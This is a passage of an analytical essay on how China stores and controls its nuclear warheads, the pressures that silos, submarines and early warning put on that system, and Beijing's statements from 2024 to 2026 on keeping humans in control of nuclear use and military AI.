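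Nobody outside China seems to know how many warheads are now in the regional depots. Stokes believed the central store held most of the stockpile. Kristensen and colleagues mention both kinds of storage but don't estimate how many warheads each holds. They also note that China is building underground facilities, which might also hold warheads, at some of its newer missile sites. If most of the warheads built since 2012 have gone to depots near the brigades, China could arm its missiles much faster than "central storage" implies, even though it still keeps warheads and missiles apart.

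### What separation prevents

Because China keeps warheads apart from missiles, neither a launch crew nor an officer at the warhead store has a complete weapon. To use one without permission, the people who store, carry, fit and fire the warhead would all have to join in or be deceived, and at each handover someone could refuse or call Beijing. Separation also protects against mistakes. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control specialist, told Minnick that China's so-called nuclear missiles "are not nuclear in peacetime", whereas American and Russian missiles on high alert could be launched by accident.

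The strength of this protection depends on who commands the regional depots, and the sources conflict. The table of missile brigades in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) gives Base 67 responsibility for the regional storage sites as well as the central one. In that case, a regional missile commander has launchers but no warheads until Base 67 hands them over. Stokes, however, testified in 2012 that each missile base managed its own depot. If so, a single general commands the inspection regiment, the transport regiment and the launch brigades in his region. Several units would still have to act together, but they would all be used to taking his orders.

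The small number of warheads in each depot would limit the damage such a general could do. Technical locks would limit it further if the commission held the codes. But if each depot holds more warheads now that the arsenal has grown, which of these accounts is right matters more than it did in 2012.

Storing warheads apart from missiles gives much less protection against an improper order from the top, such as the one Lin may have given in 1969. If the order has the right form, requiring several units to carry it out does little more than delay it.

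### What it costs

Cunningham considers separation a real sacrifice because of the delay. Missiles without warheads cannot retaliate, so an enemy that struck before the warheads arrived would not need to destroy every missile. Keeping most warheads in one place increases this vulnerability. Hans Kristensen told Minnick in 2010 that the regional depots made up for the vulnerability only "somewhat", because there were also few of them.

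Kristensen and colleagues are less worried in their 2026 estimate because they expect any nuclear attack on China to follow a period of rising tension, and perhaps conventional fighting, which would leave time to mate the warheads to missiles. They also think no enemy could be sure of destroying every launcher in tunnels scattered across China's mountains. They differ from Cunningham mainly over how much warning to assume. Keeping warheads apart from missiles does China little harm if it has weeks of warning, but could deprive it of most of its ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Chinese leaders have evidently judged that risk acceptable for about sixty years.

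Storing warheads apart from missiles has some advantages for the defender, because an enemy who finds a launcher still does not know whether it has a nuclear weapon or will ever get one. Stokes told Minnick that China had relied on uncertainty about numbers and locations to deter attack. The same uncertainty makes analysts' work harder. The Washington Times (2010) reported an inference from Stokes's study that China might be preparing long-range missiles with conventional warheads, because it seemed to be adding missiles faster than nuclear warheads. The warhead stockpile has since grown to about two and a half times its estimated 2012 size.

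Moving warheads out of storage is also hard to hide completely. A foreign government that noticed it would learn that China was preparing for nuclear war, and might be tempted to strike first. But Beijing may want others to notice. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) describes raising the alert level under a nuclear threat as a way to deter the enemy. If Chinese forces kept their warheads on missiles all the time, they could not send this signal by moving them out of storage.

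So well before the question of launching came up, China's leaders would have to decide whether to bring warheads and missiles together. They would probably have incomplete intelligence and some fear of provoking the attack they wanted to prevent. The 2024 affirmation concerns decisions to use nuclear weapons and does not obviously cover this earlier decision.

### Competing explanations

China's small arsenal probably explains why separate storage was attractive in the 1960s and 1970s. A state with a few dozen warheads can guard them more cheaply in one place, and it may not have enough trained technicians for several sites. If this were still the main reason, separation should have faded as the arsenal grew. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s in 2020, and it is now about 620, yet nearly all the warheads are still in storage. Stokes suggested in 2012 that China's emphasis on security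 over efficiency might limit the size of its arsenal, but the arsenal has grown even though that emphasis seems to have survived. The change in storage could still be delayed, since new silos and crews take years to bring into service.

No first use explains why China can tolerate a slow system better than it explains why China would choose one. The pledge does not forbid putting warheads on missiles, and a state that expects to be hit first has a greater need for weapons that will survive. China might keep them apart to convince other countries that its pledge is sincere, since a force without warheads on its missiles cannot launch a surprise attack. But a government with that aim would presumably advertise the practice. The passages on alert and safety in the ministry's report do not mention it, and refer only to a "moderate level of alert". The nuclear policy section of the white paper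 from China's State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), does not mention it either.

The official explanation, so far as there is one, is safety. Both documents say that strict laws, regulations and "reliable technical means" cover storage, transport and training and prevent any unauthorized or accidental launch. A similar phrase had already appeared in the 2008 defense white paper, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*. The ministry adds that China's nuclear weapons have never had a safety or security problem, which no outsider can check. It also says that China has had such technical means since it first possessed the weapons. These cannot have been modern locks in the early decades, since Cunningham finds that China relied mainly on keeping warheads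 and missiles apart until the 1990s.

Safety from accidents partly explains why China stores warheads apart from missiles, but separation prevents some accidents and makes others more likely. A warhead in a tunnel cannot be launched by mistake, but it has to be lifted, driven and fitted more often than one that sits on a missile for years. Each move is a chance to drop it or lose track of it. In 2007, American crews mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads to Louisiana after an error in moving weapons between storage and an aircraft. A government that cared only about accidents might well decide to move its warheads as little as possible.

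The Chinese statements do not distinguish accidents from disobedience, and may not have been meant to. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a Washington research organization, observes that English speakers usually assume safety and security are distinct, whereas in Chinese thinking they sometimes overlap. A single Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both. When Beijing writes that its weapons are *anquan*, it may mean that they will not explode by accident, that no one will steal them, or that no officer will fire them without orders. Safety in this broad sense includes much of what foreign analysts call political control.

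Political control explains more of the record than the other motives do. It explains why warheads go to missile units only on an order from the top, why China kept storing them separately after it probably acquired locks, and why leaders were willing to accept a more vulnerable force. In the 2010 report, Stokes attributed the special handling of warheads to their political significance and the consequences of an accident or unauthorized use. Kristensen, commenting on that report, attributed it to both the commission's interest in control and China's nuclear policy.

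Bureaucratic habit is also a serious explanation for why China still stores warheads separately from missiles. China had an organization for storing warheads before it had any warheads or a missile force. Base 67, formerly Base 22, has tunnels, trains, specialists and a general whose job depends on the present arrangement. Bureaucracies can outlive their original purpose, and separate storage might have continued after locks arrived because nobody ended it. Xi's reorganization of the whole military in 2015 and 2016 is evidence against this explanation. He abolished institutions far more powerful than Base 22 and had an obvious opportunity to spread the warheads among the missile brigades, but he left the base with much the same job.

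The survival of centralized warhead custody suggests that China's leaders still value it. They seem to want to be the only people who can begin preparations for nuclear war, however much they trust everyone else. This does not imply that they think missile officers are disloyal, because those officers' own service has held the warheads since about 1980. China's no-first-use policy and its expectation of some warning seem to have kept the arrangement's drawbacks small.

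## How silos, submarines and early warning strain separate storage

A warhead stored in a Shaanxi tunnel cannot arm a submarine already at sea, and it is of little use to a silo that an enemy could destroy within half an hour. Since 2020 China has dug hundreds of silos and begun near-continuous submarine patrols. It has also fielded many regional missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and some missile units practice launching at very short notice. These developments give the commission reasons to put many warheads on missiles, but they do not prove that it has done so.

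*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Hui Zhang, 2026) attributes the expansion mainly to fear that the United States could destroy China's missiles on the ground and intercept any that survived. Leaders with that fear would presumably find it harder than their predecessors did to accept storing warheads apart from missiles. But Zhang also counts readiness among the new force's real limits.

### Silos and what is in them

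The best-documented change is the construction of the three silo fields in the northern deserts, which began in March 2020. Kristensen and colleagues used commercial satellite images to count 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The fields are farther inland than nearly all of China's other intercontinental missile bases, and American conventional cruise missiles cannot reach them.

The number of silos that hold missiles is harder to determine. In its annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the U.S. Department of Defense judged that China had "likely loaded" more than 100 of them with DF-31-family missiles. A year earlier, it had mentioned only "at least some". General Anthony Cotton, then commander of U.S. nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2025 that the loading was probably continuing.

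Kristensen and colleagues examined satellite images of all three fields from several companies and found no widespread loading. One of them, Matt Korda, suggests in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (2026) that the Pentagon's claim may rest instead on secret intelligence from informants or intercepted communications. The images do not refute the claim, since crews could have loaded missiles when no commercial satellite was overhead. However, the Pentagon counts 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles, which implies that many launchers are still empty. Despite this uncertainty, the title of the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* presents the loading as a fact.

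The Pentagon's finding concerns only missiles, and a silo can hold a missile without a warhead. Kristensen and colleagues do not know whether the silo missiles would carry warheads in peacetime. They think China might keep the missiles unarmed and add warheads in a crisis, partly as a signal.

They infer that each field would need its own warhead store, probably underground to protect it from the desert's floods, heat and dust. Their images show tunnels that might serve this purpose. Hami has two underground complexes, which China finished in 2022 and 2023, and workers were still digging one at Yumen in March 2026. No such site is known at Yulin. If the tunnels hold warheads, those warheads may be a short drive from the silos instead of a long rail journey away in Shaanxi. Crews would still need far longer to arm a hundred silos than an incoming missile would take to arrive.

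### Submarines on patrol

Nobody can deliver a warhead to a submarine on patrol. If its missiles left port without them, the patrol is practice.

The Pentagon reported in 2022 that China's six missile submarines had begun "near-continuous" deterrence patrols the year before, and in 2024 that the patrols had probably continued. Kristensen and colleagues take this to mean that at least one boat patrols intermittently, which fits what they see in satellite images. On March 8, 2026, for example, all six were in port or at a shipyard. The Pentagon's 2025 report does not mention the submarines. Korda attributes this to officials changing the report's format to concentrate on new information, rather than to a changed assessment.

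Images of a submarine leaving port don't show what is in its launch tubes. US officials privately told Kristensen and colleagues that warheads are aboard, but nobody has confirmed this publicly. If it is true, the commission has made a large exception to its practice of keeping warheads away from the armed services. In July 2025 Chinese state television showed a sailor on patrol saying his unit would fire "without hesitation" when the order came. His remark is consistent with an armed submarine, but a sailor on a practice patrol would probably say the same on television. Western officials have said the United States and its allies already try to track the submarines as if they were armed.

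If the warheads are aboard, the commission must decide what a crew can do when it hears nothing from Beijing. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a submerged submarine can receive only short, slow messages unless it comes close to the surface, where an enemy may find it.

China could lock the warheads and keep the codes ashore. The crew could not launch on its own, but the missiles would be useless if an attack destroyed the people with the codes or every transmitter that could send them. China could instead let the crew fire without codes from shore and leave it written instructions in a safe, as Britain does. The missiles would then remain usable if Beijing were destroyed, but the commission would have to trust a captain more than it is known to have trusted any missile officer. China could also install a device on board that unlocked the weapons if no message came from shore for long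 enough. That would give a machine some of the authority that Britain gives to the written instructions. There is no public evidence that China has built such a device.

The navy can also reduce the risk of losing contact with a submarine by keeping it close to shore, where communication should be easier. Kristensen and colleagues expect that in a war China would keep its submarines in protected waters, in the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea off northern China, because the submarines are noisy and easy to hunt in the open ocean. Staying there would limit what their missiles could reach. The newer JL-3, with a range of about 10,000 kilometers, could hit the northwestern continental United States from the Bohai but not from the South China Sea. Since May 2025, a missile submarine has occasionally appeared at a northern base where none had been seen for almost a decade, though its purpose there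 is unclear.

Submarines are hard to reconcile with central custody of warheads, but they put less pressure on leaders to decide quickly than silos do. If a hidden submarine survives the first attack, the commission can wait hours or days before deciding whether to fire, and can send the order through whatever transmitter still works.

### Missiles with two roles

The DF-26 is a truck-mounted missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Its range of about 4,000 kilometers is enough to reach the American bases on Guam. Kristensen and colleagues estimate from Pentagon figures and satellite images that China has about 300 DF-26 launchers in eight brigades. They infer that about 100 nuclear warheads are meant for these missiles by assuming that roughly a third of the launchers have a nuclear role.

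Some analysts have described a "fast switch" that lets a crew swap nuclear and conventional warheads, perhaps even after the missile is on its launcher. Kristensen and colleagues think the practice is probably more limited, because nuclear missions need special equipment, software and personnel. At least one brigade, at Korla in Xinjiang, reportedly trains for both missions. Images of the trucks can't show how common this is.

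The ability to swap a DF-26's conventional warhead for a nuclear one quickly is only useful if a nuclear warhead is nearby. China would first have to send nuclear warheads out with the launchers, or at least to a depot close to them. The chain of command would also have to change with the warhead, so a crew might fight for days under a regional commander and then have to stop taking his orders when it switched to a nuclear warhead.

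An enemy would have trouble telling whether a launcher carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Kristensen and colleagues warn that the enemy could mistake preparations for a conventional strike as nuclear and attack first. American analysts tend to assume that China mixes nuclear and conventional forces on purpose, but Chinese specialists often do not, according to work by David Logan summarized in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025).

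### Readiness drills

In 2024 the Pentagon described China's missile force as partly disassembled but said some units were at heightened readiness. It also said brigades practiced "high alert duty", in which one battalion stands ready to launch rapidly. These statements presumably rest on intelligence. Kristensen and colleagues point out that such drills do not require nuclear warheads on the missiles, although they cannot rule out that warheads are present.

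A Chinese report describes an exercise in November 2021 in which umpires told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual response is to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch from where they stood. It is unclear from the report whether the unit was nuclear or conventional. If it was nuclear, the commander's decision is puzzling, because a battalion commander has no authority to fire without an order from the commission. The exercise may have assumed that this order had already arrived.

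In December 2024, according to U.S. Department of Defense intelligence, China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center into the west of the country. The Pentagon infers that China was practicing the rapid launches it would need to fire missiles from several silos before an attack lands.

### How many warheads are on missiles

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 34 warheads were on missiles in January 2026, based partly on the officials' private remarks about submarines and on US intelligence that some land-based missiles reach higher readiness during exercises. One submarine with a full load of twelve single-warhead missiles would account for about a third of the total. If the officials are wrong about the submarines, the real number could be much lower.

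The Pentagon has not published its own estimate of how many Chinese warheads are on missiles. Several of its reports called China's warheads "operational", and Cotton called them "deliverable", which can suggest that they are already on missiles. Kristensen and colleagues object to "operational" because the United States and Russia keep their operational warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, and China mostly does not. If China had put warheads on the missiles in all of the 100 or more silos that the Pentagon believes are loaded, the number on missiles would be at least three times Kristensen and colleagues' estimate, but the Pentagon has not said that China has done this.

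Kristensen and colleagues disagree more with the Pentagon about the future. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness. Kristensen and colleagues think that the purges may work against this and that China can retaliate credibly without putting warheads on missiles in peacetime.

### Early-warning counterstrike

The strongest reason to keep warheads on silo missiles would be a plan to launch them before an incoming attack lands. Chinese writers call this an early-warning counterstrike, and Americans usually call it launch on warning. The Pentagon thinks China probably made progress toward it in 2024 and will keep training for it through the decade. In April 2026, US Air Force general Andrew Gebara told a House subcommittee of a "policy shift" toward this posture. Cheng, then a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also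 thinks China is likely adopting it, though Cheng is unsure how much verification China will require and how much authority it will delegate.

These judgments are inferences from satellites, radars, silos and drills. Kristensen and colleagues consider it just as likely that China wants to be able to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis, without necessarily launching on warning alone.

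In an early-warning counterstrike, events would unfold roughly as follows.

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines. China probably had five such satellites by early 2025. The Pentagon reports that they can detect a launch within 90 seconds and that an alert reaches a command center within three to four minutes.
2. Large ground-based radars pick up the approaching missile from thousands of kilometers away. They provide a second kind of evidence that does not depend on heat.
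3. Officers, with the help of software, combine the data and judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it will land.
4. China's leaders decide whether to retaliate.
5. The commission sends the order, and the launch crews check that it is genuine.
6. The missiles leave their silos and get clear before the enemy's warheads explode.

The warheads have to be on the missiles before the first of these steps, since there is no time to fit them afterwards.

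The time leaders have to decide depends on the missile's flight time. The table below estimates this for a 30-minute flight, typical of a missile fired from the United States, and for a 15-minute flight from a submarine. It uses the Pentagon's alert times for both. China has published no times for the later steps, so the table assumes that it takes four minutes to assess the alert and reach the leaders, and that the order must go out six minutes before impact.

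| Minutes after the enemy's launch | 30-minute flight | 15-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches the command center | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Leaders receive an assessment | 7–8 | 7–8 |
| Latest time to send the order | 24 | 9 |
| Time left for leaders to decide | 16–17 minutes | 1–2 minutes |

The Pentagon does not make clear whether the three to four minutes start at the enemy's launch or when a satellite detects it. If they start at detection, leaders lose up to another minute and a half. In the submarine case, with a ten-minute flight, they could then have to give the order at about the moment the alert arrived.

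Leaders would also have only satellite data for most of the sixteen minutes. A missile that covers 10,000 kilometers in 30 minutes averages about 330 kilometers a minute. A radar near the target with a range of 3,000 kilometers would therefore detect it about nine minutes before impact, or 21 minutes after launch. Placing the radar 1,000 kilometers closer to the attacker would add three minutes of warning. Leaders who insisted on radar confirmation would have between three and six minutes to decide, even in the slower case.

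A missile fired from a nearby submarine might come within radar range almost at once, so confirming the attack would take less time, but leaders would have hardly any time to act on it. The silo fields are far inland, so many submarine-launched missiles would take longer to reach them. Beijing is much nearer the sea, so an attack on the leaders themselves could land first.

Who must approve a launch is still an unanswered question, and these time limits make it more pressing. Sixteen minutes might be enough for the commission and the Politburo Standing Committee to confer, if everyone was awake and near a secure telephone. With one or two minutes, either Xi would decide alone or the leaders would need to have agreed on a response beforehand.

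### Authority and influence

China's leaders may be giving up some physical separation while keeping their other controls on nuclear weapons. In its 2026 treaty report, the Foreign Ministry still called nuclear command "highly centralized", and technical locks could provide some of the protection that separation does now. Korda notes that the combination of satellites and radars resembles the American and Russian systems, which use two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before leaders authorize a launch. Kristensen and colleagues believe that China has planned for decades to arm its older silo missiles in a crisis and launch them before an enemy could destroy them.

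The time budget supports a less reassuring interpretation, in which leaders keep the authority but their decisions depend largely on sensors and software. With 16 minutes, a leader can at least question the officers who assessed the attack, although they will be looking at the same screens. Two minutes is too short for that. The engineers who chose how strong a signal must be to trigger an alert would already have shaped the decision, perhaps years before.

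These interpretations are compatible, because one is about who may give the order and the other is about what that person knows. The evidence for the first is stronger. No source reports that China has delegated launch authority to an officer or a machine, while the case for a shift in influence so far rests on arithmetic rather than observations from China.

How much influence shifts depends on whether the leaders feel they have to launch before impact. The silo missiles could be destroyed if they weren't launched by then, but leaders who doubted a warning could still wait and retaliate with whatever survived. China has about 130 truck-mounted intercontinental missiles, and some of them would probably survive in their mountain tunnels.

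But this option depends on the supply of warheads, and in a surprise attack most of China's warheads might still be in storage. Partial separation could make the time pressure worse. If China armed its silos and left the other warheads in the tunnels, its ability to retaliate would depend heavily on the silo missiles, which leaders would have to launch on warning or lose.

### Beijing's denials

China's government denies that its nuclear policy has changed. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control repeated the no-first-use pledge and said that China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires and "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". When reporters asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian about the Pentagon's claims on the silos, he did not address the details, according to The Edge Singapore. He accused Washington of creating a pretext for upgrading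 its own nuclear forces.

Chinese officials have often called American reports exaggerated. But Kristensen and colleagues note that the government has barely acknowledged the silo fields and has not denied building them. The officials' denials concern policy. China has never publicly promised to keep its warheads apart from its missiles, so it could arm every silo without contradicting the white paper's no-first-use pledge.

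Cheng finds that China still appears to follow no first use in both its doctrine and its force operations. Launching on warning fits that pledge if the warning is correct, because the enemy has already launched. If the warning were false, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons, whatever its leaders believed when they gave the order. A government that takes the pledge seriously has a reason to wait for better evidence, even if it loses some of its silos by waiting.

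## What Beijing has said about human control of nuclear use

Until November 2024, China had never said publicly that a human must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its doctrine arguably implied this by reserving launch orders for the commission. The United States, Britain and France had already stated that principle in writing, in broader terms than Xi later accepted.

### The Western commitment of 2022

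Britain made the commitment first, in its June 2022 strategy for military AI. It promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons whatever part AI came to play in its strategic systems, and it encouraged other nuclear states to do the same. In August, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), promising to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these texts and those of the other nuclear states.

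The words "informing" and "executing" extend the promise beyond the authority to order a launch. To keep it, a government must also involve people in producing the warning that reaches the leader and in carrying out the leader's order. But the three governments did not define "critical", so each can decide which actions count. It is also unclear what involvement means for a warning system, since an officer who watches a screen while software sorts satellite signals is involved in some sense.

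The American phrase for the principle, a human "in the loop", has a similar weakness. The Pentagon adopted a definition in 2012 for weapons that need a human operator to select and authorize each target. That definition works for a missile battery, but it is hard to apply to software that estimates whether an attack is under way, because such software does not select targets.

China made no matching promise, although its government had warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and upset the global strategic balance (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to make the same statement as the three Western governments. Two months later China broke off its talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks,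 blaming American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

That September, Seoul hosted the second international summit on responsible military AI. Its closing document, the "Blueprint for Action", repeated the 2022 language on informing and executing nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the document, but China did not.

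### The Lima affirmation

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, about two months before Biden left office. Each government published its own account of the meeting, known as a readout. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints both in English, and the White House archive also has the American text. The passages on AI compare as follows.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
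|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | They "stressed" the same need, in otherwise identical words |
| AI in general | Address the risks of AI, improve its safety, cooperate internationally and promote AI for good | Cooperate internationally and promote AI for good |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop the technology prudently and responsibly | No statement |

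The sentence on nuclear use is almost the same in both governments' readouts, so diplomats very probably agreed on it beforehand. Because China also published it, the American account is not the only evidence of what Xi accepted. The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had not made such a statement before. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, thought the White House readout largely repeated the previous year's and called this sentence its one notable development.

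The sentence does not mention artificial intelligence. Both governments put it in a paragraph about AI and plainly had AI in mind, but read literally, it covers any device that would take the decision away from people. A simple timer that fired China's missiles after a week of silence from Beijing would also violate it.

The sentence is otherwise narrow. It covers "the decision to use" nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform and execute that decision, which the Western governments had included. Readers have often taken it to mean more. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025), by a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, cites it as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch. There may be such a consensus, but Xi and Biden did not mention execution.

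The Chinese readout omits the White House readout's sentence on prudence in military AI. The White House attributed that part of the discussion to both presidents, as does the Arms Control Association's summary. Xi may well have agreed with it, since readouts are selective and an omission does not prove a refusal. But China never published the sentence, which would have been the only part of the Lima text to cover conventional forces.

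### Why China agreed

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefed reporters the same day. Asked how imminent the threat was, he said he was not suggesting that anyone had been about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

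So the American official promoting the agreement did not think it had stopped China from doing anything. China had presumably kept people in charge of its launch decisions while declining to say so, and it kept them in charge after its diplomacy changed in Lima.

Another reporter pointed out that China had refused to sign the Seoul text and asked whether its position had changed. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing and said only that the two governments now had an agreement that they had not had at their previous summit, in Woodside, California, in November 2023.

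In September China turned down a document that covered information and execution, and in November it accepted a sentence that covered only the decision. One explanation that fits this difference is that Chinese leaders wanted to keep open the option of using AI in early warning or in transmitting orders. This explanation matters most for judging what Beijing would tolerate, because it would mean that China left those functions out on purpose.

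The evidence for this is thin, however. The Seoul document covered much besides nuclear weapons, and China could have objected to any of it. China may also have preferred to make a concession to an American president, as one great power to another, than to join a long list of signatories at a summit hosted by an American ally. It had endorsed the closing statement of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, so it did not object to the summits in general. The Biden administration obviously wanted a short sentence that both sides could accept before it left office, so the narrow wording may have been as much an American choice as a Chinese one.

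China did not reopen the risk-reduction talks it had broken off in July. Sullivan hoped the sentence would become a foundation for further work on nuclear risks, but said he was not predicting any and had no assurances from the incoming Trump administration.

### China's statements since Lima

In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China wrote that people must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, to prevent unauthorized actions. This is broader than the Lima sentence because it is not limited to nuclear weapons, although China can choose which systems count as "relevant."

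The white paper is also weaker in one way, because a person can bear "ultimate responsibility" for a decision without making it. A commander, for example, can take responsibility for what an automatic air defense system does in his absence. If China required only "ultimate responsibility," a program could make the decision and a person could answer for it afterwards. The second half of the sentence requires more than that, but "human control" is undefined there, as it was in Lima.

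But the reason China gave, preventing unauthorized actions, is also its stated purpose in guarding its warheads. This is a small piece of direct evidence that Chinese officials see unauthorized actions by machines and by officers as related problems. It doesn't show that they would deal with both in the same way.

At the third military AI summit, in Spain in February 2026, China again declined to endorse the closing document. So did the United States, whose own commitment on nuclear weapons is more detailed than China's. Refusing to endorse such a document is therefore not a reliable sign of a government's plans for its missiles.

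The NPT review conference met in New York from April 27 to May 22, 2026, and ended without an agreed document, so it produced no common text on AI that could have added to China's commitments. Several nuclear states restated their positions in national reports. The Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Russia wrote that human judgment plays a decisive part in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its highest leaders, and France cited the 2022 commitment.

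The Arms Control Association's July 2026 review quotes from these three reports, but for China it cites only the Lima sentence and the white paper. This suggests, but does not prove, that China's report to the conference contained nothing as specific. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

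China has repeated the general principle of human control several times since Lima. It is not known to have extended its nuclear commitment to warning or execution, and its public statements have mostly been about weapons and AI in general. By 2026 its promise was no longer unusual, since India, Pakistan and the other four nuclear states recognized by the NPT had made similar statements.

### Three meetings with Trump

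Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After each meeting, American officials reported an understanding, which the known Chinese accounts either omitted or described differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 14–15 | Trump had a "very good understanding" with Xi on the concept of denuclearization | Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control |
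| Washington, September 24 | The leaders agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents, and on the term "super intelligence" | The two countries can continue their dialogue on AI, which must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | The leaders agreed that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" | Xi called for AI to remain under human control; no military agreement |

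Trump told reporters in Beijing that he had raised denuclearization and received a positive response, but that nobody had committed to anything. Davenport found no mention of this in Wang's statement. The White House also announced that the presidents shared the goal of denuclearizing North Korea, which Chinese statements did not confirm either. Both sides did publicize a new name for their relations, a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability". Davenport thinks the phrase is as much about politics and economics as about nuclear weapons.

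AI was more prominent in September. Before Xi arrived, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi asked for safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted limits on the technology. According to the Chinese readout that Lonergan quotes, the two countries could keep discussing AI's risks and benefits and work together to prevent its misuse, and AI "must be kept under human control".

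The White House was more concrete in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue's next exchange was due by November.

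The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If Xi did agree, the Chinese state news agency's report from Shenzhen two months later does not reflect it. The Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), uses "super intelligence" only when paraphrasing Trump, and "artificial intelligence" when paraphrasing Xi. The difference is minor, but it is a reason to be careful about how much agreement to read into an American summary.

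### The Shenzhen claim

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he described the agreement accurately, it would matter more than the Lima statement for understanding Beijing's views on machines in general, because it would extend the principle of human control beyond nuclear weapons.

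Bessent described the agreement in three ways that do not quite match. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. The first version covers every military decision, but the other two would leave many decisions to machines, such as a drone's choice of target in a battle that a general has already ordered. Bessent did not say what makes an action major.

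All three also use a weaker verb than Lima, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Bessent's first version assumes that AI will make military decisions, with a human somewhere in the process. A television interview shouldn't be read as strictly as a treaty, but no treaty or joint statement is available. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

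In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Neither that account nor the longer Chinese version mentions military decisions. No Chinese official is publicly known to have confirmed what Bessent said.

There are at least three ways to explain the gap. Bessent may have applied Xi's general remark about human control to military operations himself. The presidents may have discussed military AI in private, and China may have chosen not to publish that discussion. Or Xi may have nodded at something Trump said, and the Americans counted that as an agreement. The first seems most likely, because Xi's published remark is close enough to Bessent's description that an enthusiastic listener could mistake it for what Bessent described. Both governments published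 the sentence they agreed on in Lima.

Xi's own words may express a fear that powerful AI could escape everyone's control, rather than a rule that an officer must approve each strike. The Chinese phrase that Yang and Wang use for human control, *renlei kongzhi*, refers to humankind and not to any particular person, so it fits that fear at least as well as it fits such a rule. Lonergan notes that Beijing also regards AI as a possible threat to the regime and the Party. A Chinese leader with that worry would want AI to obey the Party, but could still give it a large role in a war.

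On the same day, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. The declaration would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima sentence if all three had been willing.

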